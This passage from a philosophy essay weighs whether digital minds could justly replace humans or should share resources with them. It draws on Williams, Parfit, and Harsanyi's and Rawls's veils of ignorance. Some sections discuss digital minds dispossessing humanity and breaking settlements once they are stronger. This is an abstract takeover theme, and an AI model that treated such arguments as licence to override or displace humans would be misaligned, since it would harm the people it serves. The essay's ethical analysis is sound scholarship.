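The argument from better lives doesn't need a cosmic level, though. Grau reports Savulescu's reply that critics of the human prejudice can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in any cosmic order. Grau thinks Williams would probably have regarded reasons that hold whatever anyone cares about as another relic of an enchanted world. Singer, however, has come to believe in such reasons. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) defend what they call impartial rationalism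 and discuss whether evolution casts more doubt on egoism than on universal benevolence. Evolution explains self-interest more easily than concern for everyone, because it would make animals look after themselves whether or not they had good reason to. That may weaken confidence in our preference for humans, but it doesn't settle what we should do with the planet.

In his second objection, Williams takes the observer seriously and imagines feeling, even for a few seconds, every pain that any creature is feeling. He says this would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet, along with any other planet that contained similar suffering. Much of that suffering comes from animals hurting each other, so he argues that the observer's admirers should also want to police nature, an idea he finds crazy. When utilitarians excuse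 themselves by saying they have better uses for their time, he thinks they are rationalising a more basic reaction.

Savulescu and Singer object that Williams has picked an observer who notices only suffering. An observer who also felt everyone's pleasures would have reason to preserve any planet where the good outweighed the bad. A utilitarian can add that unbearable pain makes anyone a poor judge, just as a surgeon who felt every incision would operate badly. This may be why Firth made his observer dispassionate.

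These replies give the observer a reason to keep the planet, but perhaps not to keep humans on it. In the earlier example, humans keep 1 percent of the resources, and 8 billion of them live at a welfare of 50 beside nearly 8 trillion digital minds at 80. Humans then supply about 0.06 percent of the welfare that the observer takes on. He wouldn't want to destroy this world, but he would hardly notice if the humans left it, and he would prefer digital minds to have their space.

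Williams makes a better point in passing, when he asks how the observer's preferences bear on what each of us should do. A neutral judge might see that the family next door would enjoy my house more than I do. It doesn't follow that they may move in, or that I may move them into someone else's house. So a successionist who is right about which future is best still has to explain why anyone may bring it about when doing so harms other people.

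### Whether value is always value to someone

Samuel answers the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. This resembles Williams's first objection. It is a fair reply to the researcher's argument about the cosmic level. It is a weaker reply to the argument from better lives, because the digital minds would be someone too. They could also say that they are valuable to themselves, and there would be a thousand times as many of them.

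Samuel could mean the stronger claim that "what is bad must be bad for someone", which *The Nonidentity Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Parfit. This idea is behind Narveson's slogan, and it implies that leaving the digital minds uncreated isn't bad.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows why this may not be enough. Suppose that causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits that person. This doesn't require that she would otherwise have been worse off, since she would not have existed. It is enough that her life is good for her, just as a short life of unrelieved pain is bad for the child who lives it. We can then compare two futures by the total or average benefit to the people who would live in each, so all the value we count is value to someone. In the example, replacement comes out slightly ahead of sharing on both measures.

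Parfit rejects the principle that uses totals because it implies what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of ten billion or more people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Neither this objection nor the complaint in *Eigenism* about a barely happy AI population applies to machines that live better than we do.

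To answer the successionist, Samuel would have to add that benefits count only if they go to those who will exist anyway. That is the strict person-affecting view, which has implausible implications about exploiting the environment. Her question "more valuable to whom?" is still worth asking of Faggella, because the people who would bear the losses in the future he favors are not the ones who would enjoy it.

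### Two veils of ignorance

The veil of ignorance is meant to get impartial results from ordinary self-interest. People choose the rules for a society without knowing which of its members they will be, so they can't favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts two versions of the device.

In the economist John Harsanyi's version, the chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires, but not which person she is. She assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone and picks the rules that give her the highest expected welfare, which are also the rules that give the highest average welfare.

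The philosopher John Rawls hides much more from his parties, who don't know how rich their society is, what anyone in it wants, or how likely they are to be in any given position. They do know general facts about psychology and economics, and that they will need liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect, whatever their aims turn out to be. Rawls argues that they would first guarantee everyone the same basic liberties, and then accept economic inequalities only if these made the worst-off group better off than any other system would.

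Suppose that 8 billion humans with a welfare of 50 and 8 trillion digital minds with a welfare of 80 already exist, and that the digital minds propose to take everything the humans have. Behind Harsanyi's veil, the chance of being human is 8 billion divided by 8.008 trillion, or about 0.1 percent. The chooser would lose 50 if she turned out to be human and gain some amount *g* if she turned out to be digital. The digital minds outnumber the humans by a thousand to one, so she accepts the proposal if

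1,000 × *g* > 50

which means that *g* only has to be more than 0.05. An improvement that a digital mind might not even notice is enough to dispossess humanity.

Rawls's parties would refuse, however large *g* was, because the worst position would fall from 50 to nothing. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a view between the two, which gives the worst position extra weight but still counts the others. With these numbers, moderate extra weight makes little difference. If the chooser multiplies the humans' loss by ten, a gain of 0.5 for each digital mind is still enough to outweigh it. If she multiplies it by a hundred, a gain of 5 is enough.

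Many humanists will want to side with Rawls here, but his rule protects whoever is worst off, human or not. If a few thousand digital minds lived in misery, they would come before any comfortable human. While humans are worst off, his rule also requires the digital minds to keep giving things up for even the smallest human gain, as long as they don't become worse off than the humans. The digital minds could find that as unreasonable as we find Harsanyi's result. But if we swap the two groups, so that 8 trillion humans could each gain 0.06 by taking everything from 8 billion gentle machines, Harsanyi's rule lets the humans do it, a result few people would be proud of.

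Rawls has another advantage over Harsanyi when artificial minds are involved. Utilitarians take people's desires as they find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of laws that satisfy racist preferences in a segregated society. The problem is worse with digital minds, because a company could manufacture a trillion minds that badly want the land where humans live. If welfare means getting what one wants, Harsanyi's chooser has to count all those desires. Rawls's parties don't know what anyone wants, so nobody can sway them by manufacturing desires.

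The two versions also cover different minds. Harsanyi's can include anything that has welfare. For Rawls, people are equals because they have two moral powers: the capacity to form and pursue a conception of their own good, and the capacity for a sense of justice. A machine with both powers would seem to qualify, whatever it was made of, but a digital mind that could only suffer would not. Parfit notes that Rawls accepted that his method can't plausibly settle how we ought to treat animals, so animals and digital minds that lack the two powers would need protection from some other principle.

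### Who stands behind the veil

The discussion so far has assumed that both kinds of mind already exist. If the digital minds haven't been built yet, somebody has to decide whether they have a place behind the veil. Arrhenius and Andersson raise the same question about future people in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*. If justice is whatever we would all agree to under fair conditions, who counts as "we all"? Rawls's parties are contemporaries who don't know which generation they belong to. He thought that gathering everyone who will ever live, or who could live, would "stretch fantasy too far". *Justice and Future Generations* finds his choice of contemporaries somewhat arbitrary.

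The table covers the earlier choice between replacement, where digital minds get all the resources, and sharing, where humans keep 1 percent. It is based on the assumptions that humans lose everything under replacement and that a being that never exists has a welfare of zero.

| Who is behind the veil | Average, replacement | Average, sharing | Worst position, replacement | Worst position, sharing |
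|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion humans alive now | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Everyone who would exist under either option | 79.9 | 79.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One representative per kind | 40 | 64.6 | 0 | 50 |
| Everyone alive once both kinds exist | 80.7 | 80.0 | 0 | 50 |

Harsanyi's chooser compares the averages, and Rawls's parties compare the worst positions. They never choose opposite options in the first three rows. But Harsanyi's chooser switches from sharing to replacement and back again, even though the two futures stay the same from row to row and only who gets to choose changes.

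The first list contains only the humans alive now, which explains why they vote to keep their share. But this list protects those people rather than humanity as a whole, because it also leaves out their unborn grandchildren. If machines could give each member of the last generation a welfare of 60 without children, the people on the same list would choose replacement.

It also leaves out beings who certainly will exist. Arrhenius and Andersson imagine a bomb in a park that kills several children, and a time bomb that kills several children some generations later. Most people would condemn both for the same reasons. Releasing a program today that will torment digital minds a century from now would likewise be wrong, even though none of its victims exists yet.

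The second list contains everyone who would exist under at least one of the options, which is 8 trillion digital minds and 8 billion humans. The list is the same length whichever option is chosen, so the future with the higher total welfare also has the higher average, and Harsanyi's chooser prefers replacement. Rawls's rule doesn't favor either option, because somebody on the list gets nothing in both. Sharing leaves 80 billion digital minds uncreated, and replacement removes 8 billion humans.

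Parfit denies that we can use such a list. We can imagine a history in which we were never born, but we can't suppose that we may turn out never to exist in the actual history. If the parties assume instead that they will certainly exist, they are no longer impartial. That would be like choosing a rule that disadvantages women while knowing that one is a man. The assumption also leads to terrible choices. In one of Parfit's two hells, ten people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equal agony for fifty years minus a day. Someone who was certain to be in one of them would prefer the second, to suffer one day less, although it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

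Parfit concludes that we can't use the veil to decide how many people there should be, and he seems to be right. So neither successionists who want to create 8 trillion digital minds nor humanists who oppose this can cite it in support. We can still use it to decide how to treat whoever exists.

The third list gives one seat to humans and one to digital minds, so the chance of being human rises from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, and both versions of the veil favour sharing. This has some appeal, since small countries also get a vote in the United Nations. But it requires deciding what counts as a kind, and Hong's theory had the same difficulty with groups. If the digital minds come in 63 designs and each design gets a seat, Harsanyi's chooser narrowly favours replacement again. Giving humanity its own seat already assumes that kinds matter and that humanity is one of them.

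The last row updates the first to a time when digital minds exist, so "everyone alive now" includes nearly 8 trillion of them. If they took the humans' 1 percent, their welfare would rise from 80 to about 80.8. Here the result depends on the version of the veil, because Harsanyi's chooser would take the humans' share and Rawls's parties would not. So the list of those alive now, like Narveson's slogan, stops protecting humans once digital minds exist, unless Rawls's rule or something like it is in force by then.

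### Settlements that several views could accept

People who disagree about the veil might still agree on a settlement. In the example, sharing gives a total utilitarian 99 percent of the welfare that replacement would. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a future near-best if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. By that standard, sharing is near-best even for someone whose ideal is a world without humans. Shulman and Bostrom's version, with 0.01 percent for humans, does even better, and they recommend it partly as a hedge against moral error.

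In the parts of the series they wrote together, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether compromise could produce a near-best future even if only some people had the right moral view. They set aside the possibility that those people might win by force, since they see no reason why having the right view would make anyone more likely to win a fight. Because each side thinks it is right, this gives both a reason to prefer a deal.

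Deals are easiest when the parties want different things. If humans mostly care about the Earth and digital minds mostly want energy from any star, they have little to fight over. A humanist who objects to digital minds existing anywhere, or a successionist who regards every surviving human as a waste of resources, cannot make such a deal.

MacAskill also lists threats among the problems for trade. A mind indifferent to suffering could threaten to create a lot of it unless everyone else gave up part of their share. Shulman and Bostrom want any settlement to include measures against the mass production of miserable lives. Humans and total utilitarians both have strong reasons to support such measures.

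A deal that both sides accept may still be unfair. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* distinguishes a rational contract for mutual advantage from an arrangement that can withstand impartial appraisal, and argues that animals have no direct claims on us under the first. Shulman and Bostrom similarly worry that weighting interests by bargaining power comes close to saying that might makes right. Humans have most of the power now and could drive a hard bargain, but if they justified it by their power, they would have no grounds to object when digital minds became stronger and wanted new terms. Shulman and Bostrom offer a better comparison with minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Many people think it right to protect these groups, even though white rhinos have no bargaining power.

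The harder problem is keeping the agreement once one side could break it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well, want to uphold the agreement and design later generations to want the same. They ask whether this would be wrong in the way that editing human embryos to make children loyal might be, and they see two differences. Programmers, unlike parents, have to choose some preferences for the minds they create. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with her loyalty, whereas programmers might build a digital mind without that conflict.

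The first difference is a good reason for choosing preferences that let everyone live together. The second is less reassuring, since a mind may lack inner conflict only because its makers removed its ability to object, as with the daughter who wants only to clean her parents' house. Makers could give digital minds the reasons for the settlement and leave them free to reject it. That would be fairer but less secure, and humans would have to decide how much security to give up.

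A settlement also keeps other futures possible. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a condition from which society can steer towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would probably face little risk of catastrophe, make its major decisions reflectively and have room for many moral views. Replacing humanity doesn't fit that description, because nobody could bring humanity back if the replacement proved to be a mistake. A permanent ban on digital minds also fits it badly.

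### What a successor would owe its own successor

The digital minds in the settlement may one day face minds that use resources better than they do. Rawls's work on saving between generations suggests how to think about this. According to Arrhenius and Andersson, he eventually had the parties choose the rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Minds of any kind can similarly ask, without knowing their place in the series, which succession rule they would want every other kind to follow. A kind that might be surpassed has an obvious reason to favour a rule that protects a share for the old kind.

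Arrhenius and Andersson mention two difficulties that Steve Gardiner raised for Rawls's proposal. The first generation has no predecessors, and earlier choices can determine how many later generations there are. Both difficulties apply here. The last kind of mind in the series gains nothing from a rule that protects kinds that have been surpassed, although it could hardly be certain that it was the last. And no kind can use the rule to decide whether to create a successor, for the reason Parfit gave.

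The share each kind keeps matters a great deal. Suppose each kind keeps 1 percent of what it holds and passes on the rest. Humans keep 1 percent of the original total, the first successor keeps 0.99 percent, and so on. After a hundred successions, the newest minds hold only about 37 percent, and they might fairly complain that too much is reserved for their predecessors. If each kind keeps 0.01 percent instead, the newest minds hold about 99 percent after a hundred successions and about 90 percent after a thousand.

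But suppose each new arrival cuts every earlier share to 1 percent of what it was. Humans then have 1 percent of everything after the first succession and one ten-billionth after the fifth. A protected share is worth having only if every successor inherits the duty to respect it along with the resources. A successor that wants the minds that surpass it to respect its share must respect the share held by humans. Humans came after many other animals, so they owe those animals a share too, and can't take it back each time they think of a better use for the land.
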